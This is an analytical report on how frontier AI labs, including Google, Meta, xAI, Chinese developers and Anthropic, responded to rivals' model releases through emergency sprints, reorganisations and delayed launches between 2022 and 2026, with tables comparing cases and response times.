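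At the December 2022 meeting, one Google executive had warned that the technology "can make stuff up", and executives had discussed limiting prototypes to 500,000 users and warning those users about false or offensive statements. An executive also said that smaller companies had "fewer concerns" about releasing such tools. Google kept some of this caution with Bard, which it opened to testers first and labelled an experiment. In June 2023 it reminded employees not to rely on code suggested by Bard or other chatbots without careful review.

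### The faults that followed

A screenshot in the blog post announcing Bard showed the chatbot wrongly crediting the James Webb Space Telescope, launched in 2021, with the first picture of a planet outside our solar system. A telescope on Earth had taken that picture in 2004. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value in the 48 hours after journalists reported the error. Hsiao later called it "an innocent mistake".

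Haste is a suspected but undocumented cause of this error. LaMDA was already prone to making things up, which is enough to explain why the chatbot got the fact wrong. Haste might explain why Google published the answer, since an employee could have checked it in a few minutes and the company was trying to make its announcement before Microsoft's. But people also miss mistakes when they aren't in a hurry, and Hsiao's remark doesn't suggest that anyone skipped a check for lack of time.

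The fall in the share price isn't a reliable measure of the mistake's cost either, since Microsoft presented the new Bing in the same week and some investors may have sold for that reason. By the May conference the shares were trading above $122, up from a low of $88 in the months after ChatGPT's release.

Google's next major embarrassment came in February 2024, when the image generator in its chatbot, by then named Gemini, produced historically inaccurate pictures of people, including racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers. Hsiao reportedly gave the team time to repair the feature, and Google restored it in August.

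Haste is again only a suspected cause, and the case for it is weaker than for Bard's error. The code red reassignments were due to end nine months before the pictures appeared. The fault seems to have come from an adjustment meant to vary the people in the pictures, which was applied to requests where variety made no sense. A team with plenty of time could have made the same mistake. A test with a few dozen historical requests would probably have exposed it, but Google's staff may have lacked the time to run one or may not have thought of it. Hsiao told Wired that the whole effort had been "like sprinting a marathon", which suggests that the pace hadn't eased much since Bard. Google clearly didn't rush the repair, since it left a popular feature switched off for about six months while its rivals offered their own.

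Later in 2024, Google's AI-written search answers advised people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza. A 2026 New York Times article, republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *How Google is starting to win the AI race*, calls the feature's release a "desperate move to play catch up". This is the most direct statement linking any of the three faults to haste, but it is the judgement of a journalist writing two years later, not an account from someone who worked on the feature.

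ChatGPT, which had prompted the code red, had done little damage to Google's search business by mid-2023. Google's share of the search market had risen slightly, to 93.1%, while Bing had 2.8%. Bard's monthly visits nearly tripled between April and June 2023, to 142.6 million, but ChatGPT had 1.8 billion. Google had built Bard quickly to defend a business that was still growing. It couldn't have known this in December 2022, and even in May 2023 a survey found that 60% of Americans aged 16 to 34 preferred asking ChatGPT questions to using Google's search engine.

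### The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind

Google announced a more lasting change on April 20, 2023, before the sprint was due to end. It would merge its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London, under DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis said the merger would speed up the company's progress and help it develop more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". Hassabis wrote in a note to staff, published by Google DeepMind (2023), that he, Pichai, Brain's longtime leader Jeff Dean and another executive had been coordinating their efforts "over recent months", which were the months of the code red. Google had reason to combine two laboratories working on similar models anyway, but the timing makes it likely that ChatGPT at least hastened the decision.

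Google extended the merger over the following years. In *Building for our AI future*, an April 2024 message, Pichai wrote that combining the laboratories had helped accelerate the Gemini models. Google had also united the teams that ran its AI computing systems so that it could decide faster which projects got chips. It later moved Hsiao's Gemini app team, which had begun as a chatbot group with a hundred-day deadline, into DeepMind as well, as it announced in *The AI opportunity*. Google expected the move to make post-training more efficient and to get new models into the app faster.

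By November 2025 the strategy appeared to have worked. Gemini 3 outperformed rival models, and Micah Hill-Smith, chief executive of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, recalls that Google had the smartest model in the world "for a brief moment" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*).

It's reasonable to give the merger some of the credit, since it put Google's best researchers and a large supply of chips behind a single family of models. But Gemini 3 came out 31 months after the merger, and Google made many other changes in between. In June 2025, for example, Pichai also made DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, chief AI architect, reporting directly to Pichai, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). Pichai also had an interest in praising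 a merger he had ordered. And the merged laboratory soon fell behind again, so the merger alone can't have been enough to keep Google in front.

### Brin's town hall and the missing flagship

Google's next problem started before Gemini 3 came out. A DeepMind engineer told Nolan that in the summer of 2025 the company failed to prioritise coding because it was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Those were the aims of the 2022 code red. Google reached the front in chat just as Anthropic and OpenAI were moving ahead with agents that write software and carry out long tasks.

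Other insiders blamed older weaknesses. 凤凰网's *外媒曝谷歌AI重组内幕* (2026), a Chinese version of a Reuters investigation, reports that coding work lacked resources because computing power was short and Gemini's leaders disagreed. Four people said bureaucracy made Google slower than its competitors to release models. If these insiders are right, three years of reorganising had not fixed the problems it was meant to solve.

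In April 2026 Anthropic previewed a powerful new model, Claude Mythos. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin then addressed hundreds of employees at a town hall and urged DeepMind to move faster. One anonymous person described the meeting, but two people confirmed that Brin had been urging key AI staff to put everything into Gemini. Brin had also returned to help during the 2022 code red, when he reportedly wrote code himself. By 2026 he held no executive title but could still steer resources toward work he favoured, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human help.

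The April episode had a trigger and a call to concentrate on one goal, but no known end date, temporary transfers or list of paused projects. It was therefore closer to continuing pressure from a founder than to a full sprint.

In May, The Times described a growing consensus in Silicon Valley that Google had caught up and might even win the AI race, and noted that 900 million people regularly used Gemini. That same week, Google introduced its next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, and Pichai promised it would "roll out to everyone next month", according to eWeek's *Google Gemini 3.5 Pro Misses June Launch Target*.

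Google missed that date and then another in mid-July. eWeek's *Google Promised Gemini 3.5 Pro by June, but It’s Still Not Here* (2026), citing Bloomberg, attributed the delay to a frantic effort to improve the model's coding, which included refreshing its training data. By August the flagship was two months late, and internal tests still showed it behind rivals in coding and other areas, two people told Cai. In early September Google's website still listed the model as "coming soon", according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). Fortune also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google had discarded several candidates because they weren't enough of an improvement on Flash, its line of smaller and cheaper models. Google never released Gemini 3.5 Pro, according to Mills's *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (2026).

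OpenAI did almost the opposite in December 2025, when executives refused a request from some employees to delay GPT-5.2. Strong rivals can make a company release a model sooner, but they also raise the standard that a flagship has to meet, and Google apparently decided that a late model was better than one that lost every comparison. Google was able to wait because its advertising revenue had risen 16% to $77 billion in its latest quarter and it kept customers supplied with Flash models. Hill-Smith told Nolan that having the best model is "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Google could do very well without it.

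But Google held the model back because it wasn't capable enough, and none of these reports mentions a safety problem. So the long delay isn't evidence that Google had become more careful about safety under pressure.

### The change of leadership

On August 5, 2026, Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and handed daily operations to Kavukcuoglu. 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026) quotes the messages to staff, in which Pichai put Kavukcuoglu in charge of Gemini model development, frontier AI research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. Kavukcuoglu became a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, without the title of chief executive.

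Gemini's two original technical leads, Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, left the same day to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Dean had been at Google for 27 years, and Alphabet was among the new company's first investors. Noam Shazeer, another co-lead of Gemini, had already gone to OpenAI in June. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell around 5% on the news.

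At a staff meeting the next day, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu announced that several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure. They said daily work in the laboratory would stay the same. Some staff worried about what would happen to projects under Dean and Vinyals, where people had enjoyed unusual freedom to do research unrelated to training Gemini. Google didn't immediately announce its plans for those projects.

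Google presented the reorganisation as a step forward in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026), and Hassabis told staff he wanted time to "focus on the big picture". The seven people Reuters interviewed tied the reorganisation to Google's effort to regain the lead in AI models. Both accounts can be true. Hassabis had begun handing the management of Gemini to deputies soon after the project started in 2023, so he may well have wanted to leave daily management, and Google may have welcomed this while its flagship was late.

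A DeepMind engineer was blunter, telling Nolan that when something at Google is badly underperforming, "their solution is just to do a huge reorg". Google denied that it was shifting power from London to its California headquarters, and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research freedom.

The reorganisation changed less about Gemini than the headlines implied. Five people told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu had taken over model development more than a year earlier. In August he mostly gained authority beyond model development. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that he now had the final say on DeepMind's major decisions. Senior managers in Google's cloud business hoped his appointment would ease their disputes with the laboratory over scarce AI chips.

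### Gemini 4's results

A month after the reorganisation, Google's best released model ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several tests. Google then began releasing Gemini 4, starting with a version called Argon, which it gave to a small group of cybersecurity partners on September 30. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced wider access on October 13. A stronger version, Carbon, followed for selected users and topped the index by late October.

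| Google model | Date of ranking (2026) | Weeks after August 5 | Position on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 3 | 4 | tenth |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 30 | 8 | level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 28 | 12 | first |
| Gemini 4 Neon | November 19 | 15 | third |

The gains were largest where Google had been weakest. Argon scored 57% on Terminal Bench 4, a test for AI agents, 53 points above Google's previous full-size model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). A month later, Artificial Analysis ranked Carbon second to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on its index of coding agents (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Neon, the model in the table's last row, replaced Argon in the Gemini app and was faster and cheaper, according to Constantin's *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026).

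Mills cites a Bloomberg report, based on anonymous sources, that some Google employees found Argon's performance lacking in internal tests. Google called the report inaccurate.

The new leader probably had limited influence on Google's rise from tenth place to first within twelve weeks of the change of leadership, because Google had started making Gemini 4 before the change. 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026) reports that Google said in July that its next generation of models was already in "our most ambitious pre-training run yet", and Hassabis praised the model's progress in his message of August 5. By then Google must have settled the model's basic design and most of its training data, and reserved the chips. Argon reached its first outside users eight weeks later, after Google employees had been trying it for some weeks. That left the reorganised laboratory perhaps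 about a month to influence it, mostly through post-training.

Kavukcuoglu oversaw model development when Google released Gemini 3, when it failed to finish Gemini 3.5 Pro, and when it trained Gemini 4. This weakens the case further, because his promotion can't explain the difference between Gemini 3.5 Pro and Gemini 4.

The timing of almost any reorganisation of this kind also makes it look more effective than it was. Companies tend to change their leaders when results are bad, and in this industry the next big model is usually much better than the last. Google hadn't released a full-size model for more than seven months before Argon, so for most of 2026 the rankings compared its small models with its rivals' largest ones. Some recovery was likely once Google finished a large model, whoever was running DeepMind.

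The reorganisation may still have helped a little. Quicker decisions about chips could have sped up Gemini 4's final training, and a leader with final authority could have settled arguments about when to release it. The work that began before August is a more likely explanation for the gains in coding. Engineers were already reworking training data for Gemini 3.5 Pro in the summer, and they could have applied what they learned from that model's failure directly to Gemini 4.

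A model that Google plans and pre-trains entirely under the new structure would be a fairer test, but such projects take so long that one probably won't appear before 2027. Even then, the effect of the reorganisation will be hard to isolate, because Google will have built that model without Dean, Vinyals or Shazeer.

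## Responses at Meta, xAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers

OpenAI and Google each ran a sprint after a rival's release and reorganised later, but neither sprint produced the model that the company went on to release. Meta took the same two steps in 2025, but the rival's release may have affected Meta more deeply, by influencing the design of its next model.

### Meta's war rooms

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that it said could match ChatGPT at a fraction of the cost. Anyone could download R1, so it competed directly with Llama, Meta's family of open models. *Meta is reportedly scrambling 'war rooms' of engineers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) relays a report by The Information that Meta had assembled four "war rooms", or emergency teams. Two studied how DeepSeek's owner had made its models so cheap to train and run. A third tried to find out what data DeepSeek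 had used, and the fourth considered how to restructure Llama along the lines of DeepSeek's models. Mathew Oldham, Meta's director of AI infrastructure, had reportedly told colleagues that DeepSeek's model could outperform even the next version of Llama.

The details of the four teams come from one anonymous employee. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company regularly evaluated all competing models, so the war rooms may have been routine work. Zuckerberg's comments a few days later make that less likely. He said DeepSeek had done a number of novel things "that we're still digesting" and that he hoped to use some of them in Meta's own technology, according to Fortune (2025).

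Meta's war rooms had a clear trigger, but nobody has reported how many people joined them, what work they stopped doing, or when the teams disbanded. Unlike in a code red, the teams had to understand a rival's product before Meta could use the lessons to improve its own.

### The redesign of Llama 4

Meta could use those lessons in Llama 4, which Zuckerberg had said might come out in early 2025. Siegler, in *Meta's 'MoE' Mistake*, quotes a CNBC report that R1 led Meta to reconsider Llama 4's basic architecture. Earlier Llama models were "dense", meaning the whole network processes every piece of text. R1 is a "mixture of experts", in which each piece of text passes through only a few specialised parts of the network, so the model costs less to run. Meta had planned a dense Llama 4, partly to support better voice features, and some of its staff wanted to keep that design. Executives chose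 a mixture of experts, partly because of DeepSeek's innovations and partly because they hoped to overtake OpenAI.

A lab has to settle the architecture before pre-training, so if this account is right, DeepSeek's release changed a stage that the code reds at OpenAI and Google came too late to affect. The timing casts some doubt on the account, though, because Meta released the first two Llama 4 models on April 5, only 75 days after R1. Ettinger and colleagues needed 56 days to train a fairly small model with a recipe they already had, and Llama 4 was much larger. Meta had far more chips, but it would still have had to design, train and test the models in those 75 days.

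More likely, Meta had started before R1's release. It may already have been training mixture-of-experts models alongside dense ones, in which case R1 only settled an internal argument. DeepSeek had also released strong models in late 2024, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *In pursuit of godlike technology, Mark Zuckerberg amps up the AI race*, so Meta could have begun to change course some weeks before R1.

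In *Llama 4's Rocky Debut*, Huang and Palazzolo report that technical snags slightly delayed the release, but conclude that Meta "may have rushed" it. Both could be true, because a team that changes its design late can miss its deadline and still have too little time to finish properly. Meta also held back the largest version, Behemoth, which suggests that it released the models that were ready and didn't wait for the full set. But Huang and Palazzolo formed their view after outside developers had examined the models, and poor results can have causes other than haste. According to the CNBC report, some developers had simply wanted a better version of Llama 3.

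### The leaderboard dispute

The voting site LM Arena ranked a version of Llama 4 Maverick as the best open model, but developers then realised that it wasn't the version they could download. LM Arena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had submitted a model customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). LM Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons voters had made and tightened its rules. It also tested the downloadable version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o.

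Meta defended itself by saying that it experiments with many versions. Despite its headline, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LM Arena hadn't specifically banned customised models and that Meta had labelled this one "experimental". Even so, Meta didn't tell leaderboard readers that the score belonged to a different model from the one on offer.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He isn't an ideal witness, since he had almost nothing to do with Llama after the first version and was leaving to found a company based on a competing approach, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. But LM Arena's statement independently supports what he said about the leaderboard.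 A more serious accusation, that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the test questions, remains unproven. A Meta executive called it "simply not true" (Fortune, 2026).

Pressure to look competitive explains the customised version better than a shortage of time, which can't account for the extra work of making one. Like OpenAI's preference-trained versions of GPT-4o, the episode shows that a company can reach a high place on LM Arena without making its model more capable, which makes a high ranking a poor goal for a sprint.

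### Superintelligence Labs

Llama 4's reception persuaded Zuckerberg to start again. That April he called Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, for advice. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) summarises a podcast in which the two men described the call. Two days after the call, Wang sent a long memo recommending a small team of exceptional people and a willingness to rebuild from scratch. At the end of June Meta created Meta Superintelligence Labs and put Wang in charge, having hired him as part of a $14 billion deal with Scale. Meta was also offering some researchers at rival labs as much as $100 million to join.

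Meta reorganised its teams from the start, with no plan to return people to their old ones, rather than lending staff to an urgent project for eight weeks. According to LeCun, Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" in Llama 4 and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

Zuckerberg's explanation is that he was unhappy with the direction Llama 4 had taken, and CNBC's sources, in an article republished by Newsio (2025), also called the model's failure a significant catalyst. The immediate trigger was therefore Meta's own disappointing product, and rivals mattered because they set the standard it failed to meet. Meta also had less experience than its competitors with reinforcement learning and had struggled to build reasoning models like those of OpenAI and Google, an older weakness that four war rooms could hardly have fixed in a few weeks.

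Meta created the new unit 161 days after R1 came out. Google had announced the merger of Brain and DeepMind 141 days after ChatGPT's launch. Both companies formed emergency teams within weeks and made lasting changes within about five months, though two cases are too few to establish a rule.

The new unit took much longer to produce a model. Its first, code-named Avocado, was expected in March 2026. The Next Web (2026) reported on April 2 that Meta had postponed Avocado to May or June because it trailed competitors, including Google's Gemini 3, in internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing. Six days later Meta released Muse Spark, which Kahn (2026) describes as the unit's first model. Muse Spark was probably Avocado, in which case the delay was weeks shorter than reported. Meta had still waited a year since Llama 4, much as Google later held back Gemini 3.5 Pro.

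Muse Spark was a clear recovery for Meta. It scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, just behind the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. It was also the first Meta model that outsiders couldn't download. DeepSeek's R1 contributed to that change, because some people at Meta were upset that it incorporated parts of Llama's architecture.

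Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on July 9, the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*. Meta therefore couldn't have built version 1.1 in response to GPT-5.6. Version 1.3 came out on September 2, in a week when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all made major announcements, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). In October, Meta released Muse Wonder, the first of the unit's models that the company calls frontier-class.

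### Meta's layoffs

Meta cut 10% of its staff in May 2026. A Reuters investigation, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), traces the cuts to a plan for AI agents to do much of the daily work under the supervision of smaller human teams, rather than to competition. Executives drew up the plan at a retreat in Hawaii that January. They discussed shrinking many teams by as much as 60%, with one round of layoffs in May and another in November. By May employees were in revolt, and internal data suggested that the agents weren't delivering the expected productivity gains. Zuckerberg went ahead with the first round but called off planning for the second.

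Competition probably contributed to the layoffs indirectly, through the cost of competing. Meta expects to spend $130 billion to $145 billion on capital investments in 2026, nearly double the previous year's total, and some investors were asking what it had to show for its spending on AI. But no rival's release prompted the layoffs, and the plan was about how Meta works internally.

Meta has since reversed some of its changes. In September it asked some employees in its Applied AI division to become managers again, according to dpa-AFX's *Meta Asks Some AI Employees To Become Managers Again In New Reorganization* (2026).

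### xAI and Musk's habit of rebuilding

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, reorganised in early 2026, around the time his rocket company SpaceX acquired it. Musk said in February that the purpose was "to improve speed of execution" and that it had meant parting with some people (Gairola, 2026, *Elon Musk Addresses xAI Exodus, Announces Reorganization*). In March he wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was being rebuilt "from the foundations up". By the end of that month the last of his 11 co-founders had left, according to Wallstreetcn's *All "Co-Founders" Resign, Musk "Completely Restructures" xAI* (2026).

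Rivals influenced xAI's turn toward coding. Musk admitted that Grok trailed Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in coding and said xAI aimed to close the gap by mid-2026, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"*. The company hired Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg from Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool. OpenAI and Google were also turning toward coding in the same months.

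However, Musk named no rival release as the trigger for rebuilding xAI. He compared the rebuilding to an earlier one at Tesla, and according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again*, this was at least the second time he had said that xAI must be rebuilt. The merger with SpaceX gave him another reason to change the company's structure, and the departures would have forced some changes anyway.

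The one project that xAI is reported to have paused, Macrohard, also fits poorly with an effort to catch up quickly with competitors. Macrohard was an attempt to build an agent that could do any office job. *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that it stopped at about the time its leader, Toby Pohlen, left, only weeks after taking over. OpenAI paused projects to free people for ChatGPT, but xAI seems to have paused Macrohard because it had lost the people to run it. Competitors were also advancing quickly on agents, so pausing Macrohard was an odd way to catch up with them.

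Rival pressure therefore explains the new hires and the mid-2026 target fairly well. Musk's way of running companies and the loss of staff better explain the scale of the upheaval. xAI probably missed the target. In July Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, wrote that the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic had "opened a large gap with the next-best AIs", in a post quoted by Platformer. This is one expert's impression of general work rather than a coding test, but it makes it unlikely that Grok had caught up.

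Evidence for work surges before Grok releases is even thinner. No reliable account gives start or end dates for a surge or attributes one to a rival's release. Many companies work harder before a launch whatever their competitors are doing, so even well-documented surges would count as a response to rivals only if their timing matched rivals' releases more closely than xAI's own launch plans.

### Alibaba and Tencent

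DeepSeek was also a domestic rival to China's big technology companies, several of which have reorganised their AI teams since R1. The fullest chronology, in Leiphone's *谷歌诺奖团队解散* (2026), covers Alibaba and Tencent and contains little evidence that DeepSeek caused the reorganisations.

Alibaba began reorganising its AI teams long before R1. Around 2022 it merged two competing language-model teams into the group that became the core of Qwen, its main family of models. In 2023 it moved language and vision researchers from its research institute, the Damo Academy, into a laboratory called Tongyi within its cloud business. At the end of 2024 it separated Tongyi's consumer products from the researchers who trained the models.

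R1 came out a few weeks later, but the next change in the chronology is from December 2025, when Alibaba put the Qwen app, its Quark app and its AI hardware into one consumer division. In March 2026 Lin Junyang, a central figure in Qwen's development, left the company. Later that month Alibaba brought the laboratory, the Qwen products and the business that sells access to models into a single group called ATH, and in April it merged the laboratory with another. If DeepSeek's success had driven these changes, Alibaba would probably have made some of them in the first half of 2025.

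Tencent's timing fits a response to DeepSeek better. In early 2025 it moved its Yuanbao chatbot from its engineering group to its cloud group, separating the app from the people who build the models, but the article doesn't attribute the move to DeepSeek. In March 2026 Tencent closed its AI Lab and sent the staff to its language-model department and a centre for joint research with universities and industry.

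Leiphone gives a more general reason for the changes: once a model is itself the product, research and engineering have to happen together, and large companies had kept them apart. Anthropic and other companies founded to build models never did. The article groups Google with Alibaba and Tencent because Google had recently disbanded the team behind its protein-structure model AlphaFold and moved many of the researchers to Gemini and coding. This kind of competition works over years and needs no single trigger. A chronology of departments might also miss a short sprint, since a company can lend engineers to a project for two months without changing its structure.

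### Anthropic

There is no public record of Anthropic declaring a competitive sprint. Two days after Altman's code red memo, Dario Amodei said at a business conference that his company didn't "have to do any code reds", according to The Information. He explained that Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, so it has less reason to worry about losing consumers when a competitor releases a new model. Analytics India Magazine's *Dario Amodei Says Anthropic ‘Doesn’t Do Code Reds’* quotes him as saying that OpenAI and Google were "primarily focused on the consumer".

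Amodei was contrasting Anthropic with a rival in difficulty, so he had good reason to make his company sound calm. Pichai denied the 2022 code red even though Google did much the same thing, and Anthropic could likewise have run an unnamed sprint that never leaked. Its one announced pause, the training delay of late 2026, was not prompted by a rival.

Still, the argument about product range is plausible. In December 2025 OpenAI had several side projects to pause. A company that had never started such projects would already have its staff concentrating on the main product. If it needed a sprint, it would have to take people and chips from work closer to its core, such as long-term research. That would be a greater sacrifice, so leaders might make it less often.

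Selling to businesses doesn't remove the competitive pressure on Anthropic, because a firm can move its work to a better or cheaper model, sometimes quite easily. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it published results in which the model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable on an independent index of coding agents, the market that mattered most to Anthropic. No code red was reported at Anthropic afterwards, which mildly supports Amodei's claim.

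Another, simpler explanation is that Anthropic was gaining business customers for most of this period and so had less reason to declare an emergency. A narrow range of products and a strong position would both lead to a calm response, so Anthropic's record isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. A better test would be its behaviour during several months of losing customers to a competitor.

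### The cases compared

Among these companies, only Meta is known to have formed emergency teams after a specific rival release, but it is not known which work was paused or when the effort ended. In the table, "on the record" means the company or a named insider said so publicly, "reported" means the information comes from press accounts, and "unknown" means there is no dependable account.

| | Meta's war rooms, 2025 | Meta Superintelligence Labs, 2025–26 | xAI, 2026 | Alibaba and Tencent, 2025–26 | Anthropic |
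|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | DeepSeek's R1 (reported) | Llama 4's poor results (on the record) | No single release; Musk blamed how xAI was built (on the record) | Unknown | None; Amodei said code reds weren't needed (on the record) |
| Work stopped | Unknown | Llama 4 team sidelined (on the record) | Macrohard (reported) | Tencent's AI Lab (reported) | Unknown |
| Who moved | Engineers in four teams (reported) | Wang and researchers from other labs (on the record) | Two hires from Cursor; all co-founders left (reported) | Research and product teams (reported) | Unknown |
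| Length | Unknown | Still running (on the record) | Unknown; target of mid-2026 for coding (on the record) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Release | Llama 4 (on the record); war rooms' contribution unknown | Muse Spark and Muse Wonder (on the record) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Lasting change | Llama's architecture (reported) | New unit and a first model without open weights (on the record) | New structure (on the record) | New AI divisions at Alibaba (reported) | Unknown |

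## How often sprints happen and how fast labs answer a rival

Of the companies covered so far, only OpenAI has said how often it runs sprints. Altman gave an estimate in a podcast interview on December 16, 2025, two weeks into the code red over Gemini 3 (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win*). He guessed that OpenAI would do them "once, maybe twice a year, for a long time" (Rogelberg, 2025, *Sam Altman says he’s ‘0%’ excited to be CEO*). He also said that code reds had historically been "six- or eight-week things" (Okemwa, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI has declared 'code red' multiple times this year*). On those figures, OpenAI would spend 6 to 16 weeks of each year in a code red, or 12% to 31% of its time.

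OpenAI told Kahn and colleagues that the holidays had stretched the December code red to eight weeks, which fits Altman's range if most of the earlier ones lasted about six. But the December code red probably ran longer than that. On February 6, 67 days after his memo, Altman told staff that the updated chat model was still days away. If the code red was meant to end when that model was released, it lasted at least nine and a half weeks. Outsiders can't check the length of any other code red, so Altman's range may describe how long OpenAI plans for them to last rather than how long they actually last.

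### Known sprints from 2022 to 2026

The table lists every publicly known case in which a rival's release or growth led a frontier lab's leaders to call for a concentrated effort. "Declared" means a named executive confirmed a formal alarm, "reported" means the case is known only from press accounts, and "similar" means an executive compared the effort to a code red. The table leaves out OpenAI's code orange over sycophancy, xAI's rebuilding and Anthropic's training delay because no rival release prompted them.

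| Start | Company and effort | Trigger | Status | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Google, code red | ChatGPT | Reported; Pichai denied declaring one | Transfers due to last until May 2023 |
| January 2025 | Meta, war rooms | DeepSeek's R1 | Reported | Unknown |
| Early 2025 | OpenAI, code red | DeepSeek | Declared | Unknown |
| Unknown, before December 2025 | OpenAI, code red | Anthropic's Claude | Reported | Unknown |
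| October 2025 | OpenAI, code orange | Google's Nano Banana, after a weak reception for GPT-5 | Reported | Led into the December code red |
| December 1, 2025 | OpenAI, code red | Gemini 3 | Declared | Eight weeks planned; probably nine or more |
| March 2026 | OpenAI, end of "side quests" | Anthropic's gains in coding and business | Similar | No end date |
| April 2026 | Google, Brin's town hall | Claude Mythos | Reported | Unknown |

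OpenAI declared two code reds in 2025, one over DeepSeek and one over Gemini 3, which is the top of Altman's range. If the one over Claude was also in 2025, the total was three, but Kahn and colleagues don't date it. They describe past threats as "ranging from" DeepSeek to Claude, so there may have been others. Mark Chen confirms earlier code reds in the fuller text of his Bloomberg interview, which Metz published as *Not the first time OpenAI declared ‘Code Red’, top executive reveals*, but he doesn't say how many there were.

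Altman was making a forecast, though, so 2026 is the better test, and none of OpenAI's known code reds dates from that year. The closest is the change of direction in March, which Tech Brew's *OpenAI's new main quest is an old one* (2026) links to Anthropic's growth. The technology analyst Benedict Evans headlined it "OpenAI re-re-refocuses" in a March newsletter (Evans, 2026). Particle.news' *OpenAI Signals 'Code Red' Pivot as xAI Enters Musk-Led Rebuild* reports that Simo described the company's posture as a "code red", but leaves out the "as if" in CTech's quotation. A tally based on the Particle.news version would include a code red that OpenAI apparently never declared.

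Even without it, one year with no code red is weak evidence against Altman's forecast. If code reds came at random, 37% of years would have none at an average rate of one a year, and 14% would have none at two a year. OpenAI may also have declared one that hasn't leaked. Altman confirmed the DeepSeek code red only in December 2025, almost eleven months after R1 came out.

That delay is a reason to distrust the table's gap between December 2022 and January 2025. Labs released fewer models in those years and may have had less to react to, but some sprints from that time could still be secret. Executives also disagree about sprints that are public. Pichai denies that Google declared a code red in 2022, while Altman believes that it did but failed to take OpenAI seriously enough, according to PC Gamer's *Sam Altman says Google is 'still a huge threat'*.

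Most rival releases seem to pass without alarm. Segreto's *The Release Clock* counts 24 flagship releases from seven labs in 2025, compared with two or three code reds and one competitive code orange at OpenAI. A rival taking the lead isn't enough to cause an alarm either. According to Globaia, a website that charts data from the research group Epoch AI, the record for the most capable model has passed from one lab to another 12 times since March 2023, or roughly once every three or four months. OpenAI's leaders evidently worry about something narrower than losing first place, probably losing users or customers.

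### Response times

A response time is the number of days from a rival's release to some later event, and it depends heavily on the choice of event.

| Rival release | Later event | Days |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 30, 2022 | Google announces Bard, February 6, 2023 | 68 |
| DeepSeek's R1, January 20, 2025 | OpenAI releases o3-mini, January 2025 | 11 at most |
| DeepSeek's R1, January 20, 2025 | Meta releases Llama 4, April 5, 2025 | 75 |
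| Gemini 3, November 18, 2025 | Altman's code red memo, December 1 | 13 |
| Gemini 3, November 18, 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2, December 11 | 23 |
| Gemini 3, November 18, 2025 | OpenAI releases its image generator, December 16 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, September 2, 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, September 3 | 1 |

Google's 68 days and OpenAI's 23 measure different things, so they don't show that labs now react three times as fast. Google had only announced Bard after 68 days, and the public couldn't use it until March, at least 91 days after ChatGPT's launch. Google was also building a new product, whereas OpenAI was putting an almost finished model into an app that people already used. Internal reactions are easier to compare, and they differ less. News of Google's code red came out about three weeks after ChatGPT's launch, so its leaders had reacted by then. Altman took 13 days,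 with a code orange already in place.

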